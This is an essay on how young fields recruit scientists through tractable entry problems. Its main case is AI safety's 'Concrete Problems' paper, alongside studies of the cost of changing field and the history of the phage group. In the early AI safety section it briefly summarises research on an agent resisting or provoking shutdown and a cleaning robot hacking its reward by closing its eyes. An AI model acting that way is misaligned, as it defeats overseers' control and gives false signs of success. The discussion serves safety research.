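# Historical precedents for recruiting scientists into a new field through tractable problems

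## What the strategy is and how its success can be judged

A young scientific field has no graduates of its own, so its founders have to recruit from older disciplines. One way is to offer outsiders an *entry problem*, a well-defined problem they can make progress on with skills they already have. The founders usually care more about a *target agenda*, the harder questions they want newcomers to work on eventually. In a *bridge strategy*, founders promote an entry problem in the hope that the people who take it up will move on to the target agenda.

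Some researchers in AI safety adopted a bridge strategy in the second half of the 2010s. They hoped that machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, would start with tractable faults in present systems and go on to ask how people could control far more capable ones. The approach has precedents. Physicists entered biology in the 1940s by studying viruses that infect bacteria, and David Hilbert's list of 1900 gave mathematicians problems to work on for decades. Later recruiters used prize races, shared datasets and laboratory tools. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked at eight young fields and movements, from bioethics to cryonics, and concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. Posing a good problem costs less than funding a professorship, but its effect is harder to judge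 afterwards.

### Why few machine learning researchers worked on AI safety

People use the phrase "AI safety" in a narrow and a broad sense. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Others mean any effort to stop AI systems from doing unintended harm. Catherine Olsson, a machine learning researcher, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI safety was "definitely not one field" but, if anything, a community of people who like the phrase. A bridge strategy relies on this ambiguity, because someone can join under the broad sense and later come to care about the narrow one.

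The narrow concern developed outside machine learning. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it in particular to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 set up what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who started Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. They and their colleagues used decision theory, and modelled an advanced AI as an agent that maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. They found, for example, that an agent will resist being switched off if it scores shutdown too low, and will behave badly enough to make its overseers switch it off if it scores shutdown too high. If the designers balance the scores exactly, the agent has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. This is a real difficulty, but a neural network researcher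 in 2013 had no system on which to test an answer. Burden et al. describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the rapid advance of neural networks then brought in money, attention and more experiments.

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei, a physicist who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before joining Google, gives his account of why colleagues kept their distance from AI safety. He says safety writers discussed AGI so abstractly that nothing they described seemed actionable. Machine learning researchers largely thought the subject was about AIs that would "malevolently rise up and attack their creators", or worried that safety talk would feed that fear. Others thought it premature. In *Transcript*, a conversation with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalls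 Andrew Ng of Baidu comparing such concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In July 2017, even OpenAI, whose leaders said they were interested in safety, had only two people on its safety team out of a staff of about 55. They were Amodei and Paul Christiano, and a third person was about to join. Amodei said that most of their colleagues thought the issue was worth considering, but that many doubted anyone could do concrete work on it yet.

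### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to answer that doubt. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about *accidents*, meaning unintended harm caused by badly designed systems, and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula that a learning system is built to maximise. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. Or the objective may be fine, but the system does damage while it is still learning or when it meets unfamiliar conditions. They drew five research problems from this scheme, posed each as a question about a fictional office-cleaning robot, and proposed experiments a reader could start with.

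| Problem | The robot's version | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | How can the robot clean quickly without knocking over a vase, when nobody has listed everything it must leave alone? | Give an agent one goal, such as moving a block, in a toy world full of vases that change position every round; see whether it learns to avoid them untold |
| Avoiding reward hacking | If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, what stops it from closing its eyes? | Build simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception, and look for learning methods that still pursue the outside goal |
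| Scalable oversight | The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object | Reveal the reward in only 10% of rounds of a simple control task; see whether the agent learns almost as fast |
| Safe exploration | How can the robot try out mopping strategies and never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet? | Assemble a suite of toy worlds with catastrophes that a clever agent could foresee |
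| Robustness to distributional shift | Habits from an office may be dangerous on a factory floor; how does the robot recognise the difference? | Train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset, and require it to know when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

A doctoral student could start on most of these problems within weeks, and none of them requires an opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues left that subject out deliberately. They argued that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative, and they contrasted their empirical approach with that of a "futurist community" in which they placed both Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky's. Yet *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, described the same five problems as long-term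 questions that were minor at the time but important for future systems. The machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks was more direct about a similar list that he and three others published in 2021. He said they wrote it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

Adversarial examples, which later became the best-known entry problem in AI safety, are not among the five. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong, as when a classifier mistakes a slightly changed photograph of a panda for a gibbon. Amodei and colleagues mentioned adversarial examples under reward hacking, as one possible weakness of a learned reward function, and noted that resistance to them would solve only part of the problem. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial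 examples* (2017) presented them as "a concrete problem in AI safety" in their own right and ended by inviting machine learning researchers to get involved.

*Concrete Problems* was warmly received, but researchers can like an entry problem and still reject the larger concern behind it. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and had publicly criticised long-term worries, was quoted in the press as saying that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei explained to Conn that critics had objected to vagueness, and that the paper offered a problem in a form where "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". But *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 blog post that itself recommends concrete problems as a way to bring philosophers and engineers together, quotes Etzioni from a newspaper report of a debate. He told the audience that worry about superintelligence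 was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

### The bridge argument, link by link

Amodei told Wiblin that nobody can do research on AGI directly because nobody can build one. The usual remedy in science is a "short term bridge", something conceptually similar that researchers can test now. He gave distributional shift as an example. Google's photo software had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and it labelled a Black person a gorilla. An AGI trained in a simulation might likewise break things in the real world. Researchers can work on the problem in current systems and update their techniques as systems grow more powerful.

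So far this is advice on method. It becomes a plan for recruitment with a further premise, which Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, records: there are more promising directions in machine learning than researchers to follow them, so what gets explored depends heavily on what researchers find interesting. Whoever supplies an interesting problem can then move people. For the plan to succeed, four things have to happen:

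1. *Entry*: outsiders take up the entry problem.
2. *Retention*: they stay in the field after their first work on it.
3. *Carry-over*: people, methods or results pass from the entry problem to the target agenda.
4. *Redirection*: the discipline makes a lasting change in what it funds, teaches, publishes and rewards.

Recruitment loses people at each stage, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entry problem attracts 1,000 researchers, that 30% of them stay, and that 10% of those who stay move on to the target agenda. Only 30 people (1,000 × 0.30 × 0.10), or 3% of the entrants, reach the target agenda. How much they matter depends partly on the size of the group they join. If only 100 people work on the target agenda, 30 more are a large addition, enough to start several research groups and supervise the next cohort of students. In a discipline of 20,000, they are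 0.15% and would have little effect on hiring. Redirecting a field therefore depends on who controls posts, grants and courses as well as on how many people arrive.

Thirty is also a gross figure. If 10 of them would have found the field anyway, the strategy brought in 20. If 15 of the original 100 also left the target agenda for the entry problem, where papers are easier to produce, the net gain is 5. The first number in the chain is the easiest for recruiters to raise, through publicity, but the extra people this draws may be the least likely to stay.

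### Three ways it can turn out

The recruiters want the discipline to start rewarding work on the target agenda. It may instead change just as lastingly in a direction they did not intend. For instance, a list of safety problems might lead machine learning researchers to value reliable products, and so speed up the release of the systems that worried the recruiters. A third possible outcome is *absorption*, in which the entry problem becomes an end in itself. Many of the people who enter stay and improve on one another's results, but the target agenda gains little. Absorption and unintended redirection can look alike from a distance because both produce an active specialty, but only redirection changes anything for researchers who never worked on the entry problem.

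Amodei was not troubled by the prospect that the work would prove to be mostly ordinary machine learning with no bearing on later systems. "I'm pretty happy in that world", he told Wiblin, since he would merely have pursued another direction in the subject. According to Kaufman, he wanted safety research to be worth doing even for someone who gave no thought to the long term. This is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the strategy, because a researcher who is getting publications and job offers from such work has little reason to move on to the target agenda. Baum told Amodei in 2016 that researchers often crowd into a popular area whether or not it is the one that most needs them. Amodei hoped for the usual dynamic, in which some people go elsewhere once a topic fills up, but those people may not choose the target agenda.

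### What would count as evidence

Growth in the number of papers is the easiest thing to measure, but it is evidence only of whether researchers are entering the field. Even there it can mislead, because one prolific newcomer may write ten papers, and almost every topic grows in a discipline that is doubling in size. It is better to count first-time authors, note where they came from, and compare the total with growth elsewhere. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that researchers wrote over nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress on the problem. A field could produce that many papers under any of the three outcomes.

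Measuring retention requires following the same people over time. A topic that yields 300 single-author papers a year may have 300 settled specialists, or 300 new people each year who write one paper and leave. One can distinguish these cases by checking whether the same people publish second and third papers on the topic, and what jobs they take.

The best evidence of carry-over is a person whose later work addresses the target agenda, or a method from the entry problem that researchers on the target agenda adopt and find useful. A sentence about long-term safety in a paper's introduction is weak evidence, since it takes almost no effort to write. An evaluation should also estimate who would have entered the field anyway, but historical cases seldom allow this.

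Redirection shows up in institutions, through courses, grant programmes and the posts that departments advertise. To count as evidence of success, these must outlast the recruiters' own money and enthusiasm. Evaluators must also check what the courses, programmes and posts are for, because a new professorship in robustness is consistent with both the intended and the unintended outcome.

### Whether a tractable problem can lead to a hard one

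One objection in principle to the whole plan is that choosing a problem for its tractability may remove the difficulty that matters. Outsiders will not take up an entry problem unless it has a clear definition of success and gives quick feedback. But the target agenda may be hard precisely because nobody can define success, or because the worst failures appear only in systems too powerful to experiment on safely. In that case, skill at the entry problem need not help with the target agenda. Carlini gave an example to an audience of alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems act on human values). His own field had a simple objective, to classify an image according to its original label, but he knew of no mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Amodei accepted part of the objection. He told Wiblin that the risk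 of short-term work is that "it doesn't generalize", and that some dangers are almost certainly specific to powerful systems.

How much the objection proves depends on what makes the target agenda difficult, and people in AI safety disagree about that. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated research areas for what a contributor adds and what a learner gains. He thought progress on robustness to distributional shift had little direct value because developers release a system once it is reliable enough, so better techniques mostly bring the release date forward. Christiano replied that developers weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better techniques would also make the released system more reliable. He added that the central task of such research is to ensure that a system keeps some property after release when developers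 can test for it only during training. The entry problem contains a large part of the real one if much of the danger comes from behaviour that testers would have recognised as bad had they seen it in training, but not if the harder part is deciding which property to test for.

The usual reply to the objection drops the claim that the two problems share a core and holds instead that newcomers learn to see the harder problem by working near it. Critch doubted the direct value of robustness research but still credited it with "high educational value". Someone who has studied it is better placed to ask how anyone could know that an operation that was safe the first thousand times, under controlled conditions, would be safe a million times in a changing world. The reply is plausible, but it makes the benefit for the harder problem depend on what people notice, and Amodei's experience at OpenAI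 was mixed. When he and Christiano showed colleagues their first concrete results, some said that they now saw how safety work was possible. Others saw machine learning work and no connection to AGI. He responded to the second group by writing another paper that spelled out the connection.

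## What it costs a scientist to change field

Even after a recruiter persuades a scientist that the target agenda matters and that someone could make progress on it now, the scientist still has to learn an unfamiliar literature and publish in it well enough to win the next job or grant, against rivals who stayed in their own fields. If that were easy, recruiters could rely on persuasion, or offer grants for the work they wanted. Researchers who study science itself have estimated how hard it is to change field by following what happens to the papers of scientists who move, and by working out how much money it takes to move them.

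### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They judged how far each paper departed from its author's earlier work by the journals it cites. A paper that cites the same journals as its author's papers of the previous three years probably draws on the same knowledge. The *pivot size* puts the departure on a scale from 0 to 1:

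pivot size = 1 − (past · new) / (|past| × |new|)

Here *past* and *new* are lists of citation counts, with one entry for each journal. The dot product multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds the products. The length of a list, |past| or |new|, is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It depends only on the share of citations that go to each journal, so a long bibliography alone does not make a move look big.

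For example, a scientist who has cited journal A three times, journal B once and journal C never has the citation vector (3,1,0). Most of the literature on the target agenda is in C, and a paper on it would have the vector (1,1,2). The dot product is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 and the lengths are √10 and √6, so the cosine is 4/√60, or about 0.52. The pivot is one minus the cosine, or about 0.48. Real vectors cover some 40,000 journals. One author in the study had modelled patterns of crime and then wrote about forecasting the spread of COVID-19, a pivot of 0.95. Another went from immune responses to HIV and influenza to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. A third had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot of only 0.18.

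Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the most-cited 5% of its field and year. The share of papers that met this standard fell steadily from 7.4% for the smallest pivots to 2.2% for the largest. This decline appeared in about 93% of fields and grew steeper over the decades in 88% of fields. Large pivots were even rarer among the very most-cited papers, so they did not appear to be high-risk, high-reward. When a scientist moved to a new broad field, the chance of a high-impact paper fell by roughly 40%.

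Published papers understate the risk of changing field, because some attempts fail before publication. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, papers that authors post before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, against about two thirds of those with the largest, a rate some 35% lower. Combining this with the 2.2% gives an author who posts a preprint very far from their previous work about a 1.4% chance of a high-impact paper, roughly a fifth of the chance for an author who stays close to it.

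### Whether moving is the cause

Scientists who change field may differ from those who stay. To remove any fixed difference in talent, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, compares each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's smallest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be high-impact than their other work, and their largest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. That 3.9-point gap is three quarters of the 5.2-point gap in the raw data. In a narrower sample of researchers with several papers in one journal, the same adjustment removed nearly half of the penalty. Selection therefore explains a good part of the raw penalty, but not most of it.

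The same person may also move at a bad moment, when ideas or funding have run out, so Hill and colleagues looked for moves that researchers had not planned. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who were building on it have a reason to look elsewhere. The study compared authors who had repeatedly cited a retracted paper with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected authors' pivots grew by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their share of high-impact papers fell by 0.7 percentage points. This supports the view that pivoting lowers impact, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect, because losing a trusted result presumably hurt these authors' work in other ways too. If the extra pivoting alone explained the fall, a pivot of a given size would reduce the share of high-impact papers by over four times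 as much as the within-author comparison suggests.

The pandemic is closer to what recruiters attempt, because an important question drew researchers in. COVID-19 papers in 2020 had a median pivot of 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers. The COVID-19 papers were too new to have gathered many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by the past record of the journals that accepted them. On average they appeared in better journals than other papers, but journal placement still fell steeply as pivots grew, which cancelled most of the advantage. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse than ordinary papers with a median pivot or less. This penalty appeared in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and with and without a grant.

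Part of the penalty might arise because newcomers have no reputation among their new readers. If this explained all of it, the penalty should disappear when the same author publishes near and distant work in the same journal, but Hill and colleagues found that it became only about 26% flatter. Lack of expertise is the likelier explanation for much of the rest. High-pivot papers tend to combine sources in unusual ways, but they lack the grounding in familiar combinations that highly cited papers usually have. Introducing newcomers to editors and inviting them to workshops therefore addresses the smaller part of the problem. Newcomers also need some way to learn what people in the field already know.

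AI systems might make that knowledge easier to acquire, but the study's data end in 2020, before researchers had capable ones. Early evidence is not encouraging. *Risky Business*, a 2026 article from the physics research funder FQxI, reports that James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues examined 41 million papers and found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Researchers who used the tools published over three times as many papers as those who did not, which gives them little reason to leave a field where they are already productive.

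### What citations miss

In a tiny field, few colleagues can cite a paper, however useful they find it. Its founders might gladly accept a recruit whose early papers nobody else notices. Hill and colleagues also found that papers from the largest pivots were 43% less likely to be cited by a later patent than papers from the smallest. But patent citations reflect practical use, which a young field may also lack. The pivot penalty is a better guide to what a scientist risks by moving than to what the new field gains, because hiring committees look at citations and journals, whatever the founders think of these measures.

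The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of the preprint. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the evaluator praised the preprint's data and broad applicability but thought it under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Hill and colleagues answer the objection about journals well, since the penalty persists when they classify references by field. Timing is harder to rule out. They obtained similar results when they counted citations over two, five or ten years, but those counts cover one paper at a time, and a pivot may benefit a scientist through later papers that it makes possible.

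Pivots are also hard to measure in machine learning, because its researchers publish largely at conferences and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. Someone who never changes topic can therefore appear to pivot every year. The larger branches of computer science still show the penalty, but its size there is less certain.

### What it takes to buy a change of topic

Recruiters with enough money could try to compensate scientists for changing field. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, regularly does something like this. Besides funding projects that scientists propose themselves, it issues *requests for applications*, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these competitions to estimate how much funding it takes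 to change a scientist's direction.

The data consist of about 20.2 million pairs, each made up of one scientist and one request that the scientist could have answered. For each pair, Myers recorded whether the scientist applied, how much money the NIH offered, and how closely the request resembled the scientist's earlier publications. The resemblance score came from an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles, which gives most weight to rare topics that two documents share. The harder it is for scientists to change direction, the more money it should take to get them to apply for topics far from their earlier work. But larger awards also attract more competitors, and the prospect of competition discourages scientists from applying, so a simple comparison would understate the effect of money. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist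 would have expected and adjusted for that number.

Scientists applied in about one pair in 1,800. In one version of the model in the paper's appendix, raising similarity by one standard deviation added 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs, while raising the purse by one standard deviation added about 4. Most of the response came from scientists whose work was already very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), puts the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity at roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

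A scientist would want about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work, according to the published estimate. That change is smaller than it sounds. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey counterpart of HIV would be an average one. The virologist would want about four times the expected funding to choose the average project over the close one. Dollar figures from before publication vary. The working-paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) gives an extra $1 million a year for one standard deviation, while Myers, in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, put the price of a 30% change at roughly $4 million. Neither figure is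 in the published abstract.

Similarity to past work mattered more than money because much of a scientist's equipment and knowledge is specific to a topic. Single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and a laboratory that bought them for one line of work may have to buy others for the next. Years of training also teach a scientist which questions are promising, and that judgement is less useful on other topics. Many scientists also like their subject. Finally, an application close to past work probably has a better chance of winning funding.

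The fourfold figure should not be applied directly to other disciplines. A machine learning researcher who moves into safety seldom has to re-equip a laboratory. The NIH also uses requests for applications partly to fill gaps that scientists have neglected, and if it offered larger grants for less attractive topics, the data would understate how strongly money attracts scientists. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost to the funder.

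Scientists who won the grants did change what they worked on, at least for a while. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had requested. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the grants did little to keep scientists in the field.

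Longer grants might help scientists change field, though perhaps not those without tenure, whom a young field most wants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academic researchers in a national survey how they would respond to hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Funders also almost always expect results in return, and Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus.

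### Two small moves instead of one

An entry problem is meant to shorten the distance to the new field, so that recruiters need not pay scientists to cross it all at once. The formula for pivot size shows how this could work. For the scientist with past citations (3,1,0), a paper on the target agenda meant a pivot of 0.48. If the recruiters offer an entry problem on which a paper would cite (2,1,1), mostly familiar journals with one citation to C, the pivot is 1 − 7/√60, or about 0.10. After that paper, the scientist's record is (5,2,1), and the target paper's pivot has fallen to 1 − 9/√180, or about 0.33.

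The result depends on where the entry problem leads and on how much the scientist has already published:

| Route to a target paper citing (1,1,2) | Pivot of the entry paper | Pivot of the target paper |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from a record of (3,1,0) | none written | 0.48 |
| After an entry paper citing (2,1,1) | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| After an entry paper citing (2,2,0) | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| From a record of (30,10,0), after an entry paper citing (2,1,1) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

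An entry paper that cites (2,2,0) is almost as easy to write as one that cites (2,1,1), but it cites none of the target literature and leaves most of the distance in place. Someone could write many such papers and end in absorption. The scientist in the last row has a record ten times as long, so one entry paper changes very little. That scientist would need ten entry papers to bring the target paper down to 0.33, although old citations eventually drop out of the study's three-year window.

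Hill and colleagues did not test whether two small moves carry a smaller penalty than one large one, and they name the sequence of moves after a first pivot as a subject for future work. Their formula can't be used to settle the question, because a pivot measures as smaller once an author has cited the new journals, whether or not the author learned anything from them. Even by the formula, the difference is small. The two moves add up to 0.43, against 0.48 for a scientist who writes one more paper on the old topic, with no pivot, and then makes the large move. The value of a good entry problem therefore has to come from teaching newcomers something they will need later and giving them a respectable publication while they learn it.

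Beginners may need less help of this kind, since they have little past work to depart from. Hill and colleagues did not test this directly, because they left out anyone with fewer than five papers. Among the researchers they included, those in their first three years of publishing already faced a penalty.

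## Training newcomers on one shared organism, as the phage group did

In the 1940s the physicists, doctors and biologists whom historians call the phage group entered a new field by studying a few viruses. Their leader, Max Delbrück, was a theoretical physicist from Berlin who wanted to find out what genes are and how a cell copies them. His recruits learned the laboratory methods in a summer course, and those from physics already knew the mathematics. By 1953 members of the group had helped to show that genes consist of DNA and to work out its structure. Biology was becoming a science of large molecules, which researchers called molecular biology.

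### Why a physicist chose a virus

Delbrück came to biology hoping that close study of life with the tools of physics might reveal a paradox that only new laws could resolve, much as the puzzles of the atom had led to quantum mechanics. In 1931 he had worked in Copenhagen under Niels Bohr, who held that physicists need to describe light both as waves and as particles, although no experiment can show it as both at once. Bohr called such descriptions *complementary* and suspected that biology might need them too. An experimenter could find out where an organism's molecules are or watch how the organism behaves, but perhaps could never do both. According to Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a lecture Bohr gave on the subject in 1932 confirmed Delbrück's decision to turn to biology. He took a physics post in Berlin because it was close to an institute for biology.

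He and his colleagues therefore worked openly on the nature of the gene, while his own underlying aim was to find new physical principles. In 1935 he published a paper with a geneticist and a radiation biologist that treated the gene as a molecule. He proposed that its atoms sit so deep in "energy wells" that only a large jolt, such as from radiation, can shift them and cause a mutation. Few people noticed the paper until 1944, when Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, based his popular book *What Is Life?* on it.

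Delbrück first tried to enter genetics by studying fruit flies. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation gave him a fellowship to visit the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues had made the fruit fly the leading organism in genetics. He found their specialised language too hard to master in a reasonable time. Then he missed a seminar on bacteriophages and went to ask the speaker, Emory Ellis, what it had been about.

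A *bacteriophage*, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It consists of roughly equal parts of protein and nucleic acid, the class of molecules that includes DNA. About half an hour after a single particle infects a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new particles. Phages are too small to see in a light microscope, but an experimenter can count them by spreading them over a dish covered with bacteria, where each particle multiplies and leaves a clear spot visible to the naked eye. Delbrück said this was beyond his wildest dreams of "doing simple experiments on something like atoms in biology", and he asked Ellis whether he could join in.

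Phage appealed to people curious about genes because it does very little except multiply. The geneticist Hermann Muller had suggested it as the simplest model of the gene as early as 1922. It also suited newcomers because phage research had little settled expertise for them to catch up on. *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* from the time of his 1969 Nobel Prize, relates that he and his first long-term collaborator set aside 25 years of other people's results and began again. Hill and colleagues traced much of the penalty for changing fields to a lack of such expertise, and in a subject that is starting afresh nobody has much of a lead. But starting afresh also meant duplicating work, since one of Delbrück's key methods, for measuring how many phages a single cell releases, essentially repeated something the virologist Macfarlane Burnet had already done.

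Delbrück also did not have to leave physics. He taught it at Vanderbilt University from 1940 to 1947, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biological research.

### The fluctuation test

Ellis went back to studying tumours in mice after a year, leaving Delbrück alone. At the end of 1940, Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phage in New York. Luria was a doctor who had grown bored with medicine and had read the 1935 paper on the gene while dabbling in physics in Rome, according to *Luria Delbrück jackpots and epiphanies*, a post on Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog. Their best-known joint work, *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), shows what a physicist could contribute to biology almost at once.

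If an experimenter floods a culture of bacteria with phage, nearly all of them die. A few survive, and their descendants are resistant too. Bacteriologists had argued since the 1920s about where the resistance comes from:

- *Acquired immunity*: every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving an attack, and the survivors pass their immunity on to their offspring.
- *Mutation*: a few bacteria were already resistant when the phage arrived, because they or an ancestor had changed by chance. The phage only removes the others.

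The only way to test a bacterium for resistance is to expose it to phage, so nobody could identify resistant bacteria beforehand. Robert Robbins, in an introduction to a later edition of the paper, quotes Luria's account of how he solved this problem. At a faculty dance in February 1943, Luria watched a colleague feed dimes into a slot machine, lose most of them and then hit the jackpot. He realized that the two explanations predict the same kind of survivors but different amounts of variation in their number from one culture to the next.

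Suppose an experimenter starts many separate cultures with at most a few hundred bacteria each, lets them grow into the hundreds of millions, and then adds phage. If bacteria acquire immunity when exposed to the phage, each one has a small, independent chance of surviving. The number of survivors per culture then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of rare independent events, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean.

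If resistance comes from mutation, the number of resistant bacteria in a culture depends on when the mutation happened. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant bacterium, but one that happened ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Each generation back has half as many bacteria that could mutate, but each mutant leaves twice as many descendants, so every generation contributes equally to the average. Because early mutations are rare, their contribution is concentrated in a few cultures. Most cultures should have few resistant bacteria or none, and an occasional culture should have enough to push the variance far above the mean.

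Luria first checked that his counting was reliable by taking ten samples from a single culture, where only the luck of the sampling could make the counts differ. He then compared separate cultures. These are the results of one experiment of each kind:

| | Ten samples from one culture | One sample from each of twenty cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant colonies | 14, 15, 13, 21, 15, 14, 26, 16, 20, 13 | 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35 |
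| Mean | 16.7 | 11.35 |
| Variance, as published | 15 | 694 |

The variance was close to the mean within one culture, as expected, but about 60 times the mean across twenty separate cultures. Three of the twenty supplied 206 of the 227 colonies, and eleven supplied none. In all ten experiments that compared separate cultures, the variance exceeded the mean, by a factor of about 3.5 to more than 600. Independent chance events at the end of growth could not have produced this much variation.

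Delbrück, who worked out the theory while Luria did the experiments, could also calculate how often the bacteria mutate. The number of resistant bacteria does not follow a Poisson distribution, but the number of *mutations* does, since each one is a rare event independent of the rest. If a culture has on average m mutations, the share of cultures with none is

p₀ = e^(−m)

In one experiment, 29 of 87 cultures contained no resistant bacteria, so p₀ is one third and m, the average number of mutations per culture, is ln 3, or about 1.10. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria. Dividing 1.10 by 240 million gives about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per bacterium per unit of time, where the unit is the time between divisions divided by ln 2. Multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the rate per division, 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one mutation per 300 million divisions.

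The theory fit the data imperfectly. The scatter was usually even larger than predicted, and a second method of calculation, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave a mutation rate about five times higher for the same experiment. Luria and Delbrück attributed this to an excess of early mutations, which leave many resistant descendants and so raise the average without changing the share of cultures that have no resistant bacteria. Neither discrepancy supported acquired immunity, which required the variance to equal the mean.

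An undergraduate in physics could follow all of this. Earlier attempts to study variation in bacteria had made little progress because the results changed from day to day, and researchers blamed the fluctuations on their technique. Delbrück and Luria recognised that the fluctuations were the evidence. After Luria wrote to him with the idea, Delbrück sent back a full mathematical theory within two weeks. But the idea came from Luria, a doctor, and depended on his months of failed attempts to get steady counts, so a physicist working alone might never have met the problem.

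### A treaty, a course and a meeting

Delbrück and Luria wanted others to join them, and in 1943 they recruited Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis whose papers on phage they had noticed. Delbrück joked that the group consisted of two enemy aliens and another misfit.

Members of the phage group could not at first compare their results, because most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated an agreement that became known as the phage treaty. Those who joined agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They gave up some freedom to choose their material, but everyone else could then check and use even a beginner's first result.

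The next year Delbrück held a summer course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Its director, Milislav Demerec, had switched from studying fruit flies to studying bacteria and their viruses. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, basic calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The test screened for a habit of mind that physicists already had and Delbrück wanted to bring into biology. The field also left them plenty to study. Lederberg (1995), in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli*, recalls that the genetics of microbes was almost unknown territory before the Second World War.

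Delbrück was the main instructor for only the first three years. Mark Adams of New York University took the course in its second summer and, according to the foreword to his phage textbook, taught it nearly every summer after that. He also published a review of the methods so that people who had never been to Long Island could learn them. Other students became recruiters. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, attended in 1947. In an oral history, Lark (2015) remembers a lunch at which Szilard decided that the young man did not need a job and should spend the summer on a course, either this one or a rival in California. Lark wrote to Demerec to ask for work that would cover the tuition. Demerec had no jobs but passed the application to Adams.

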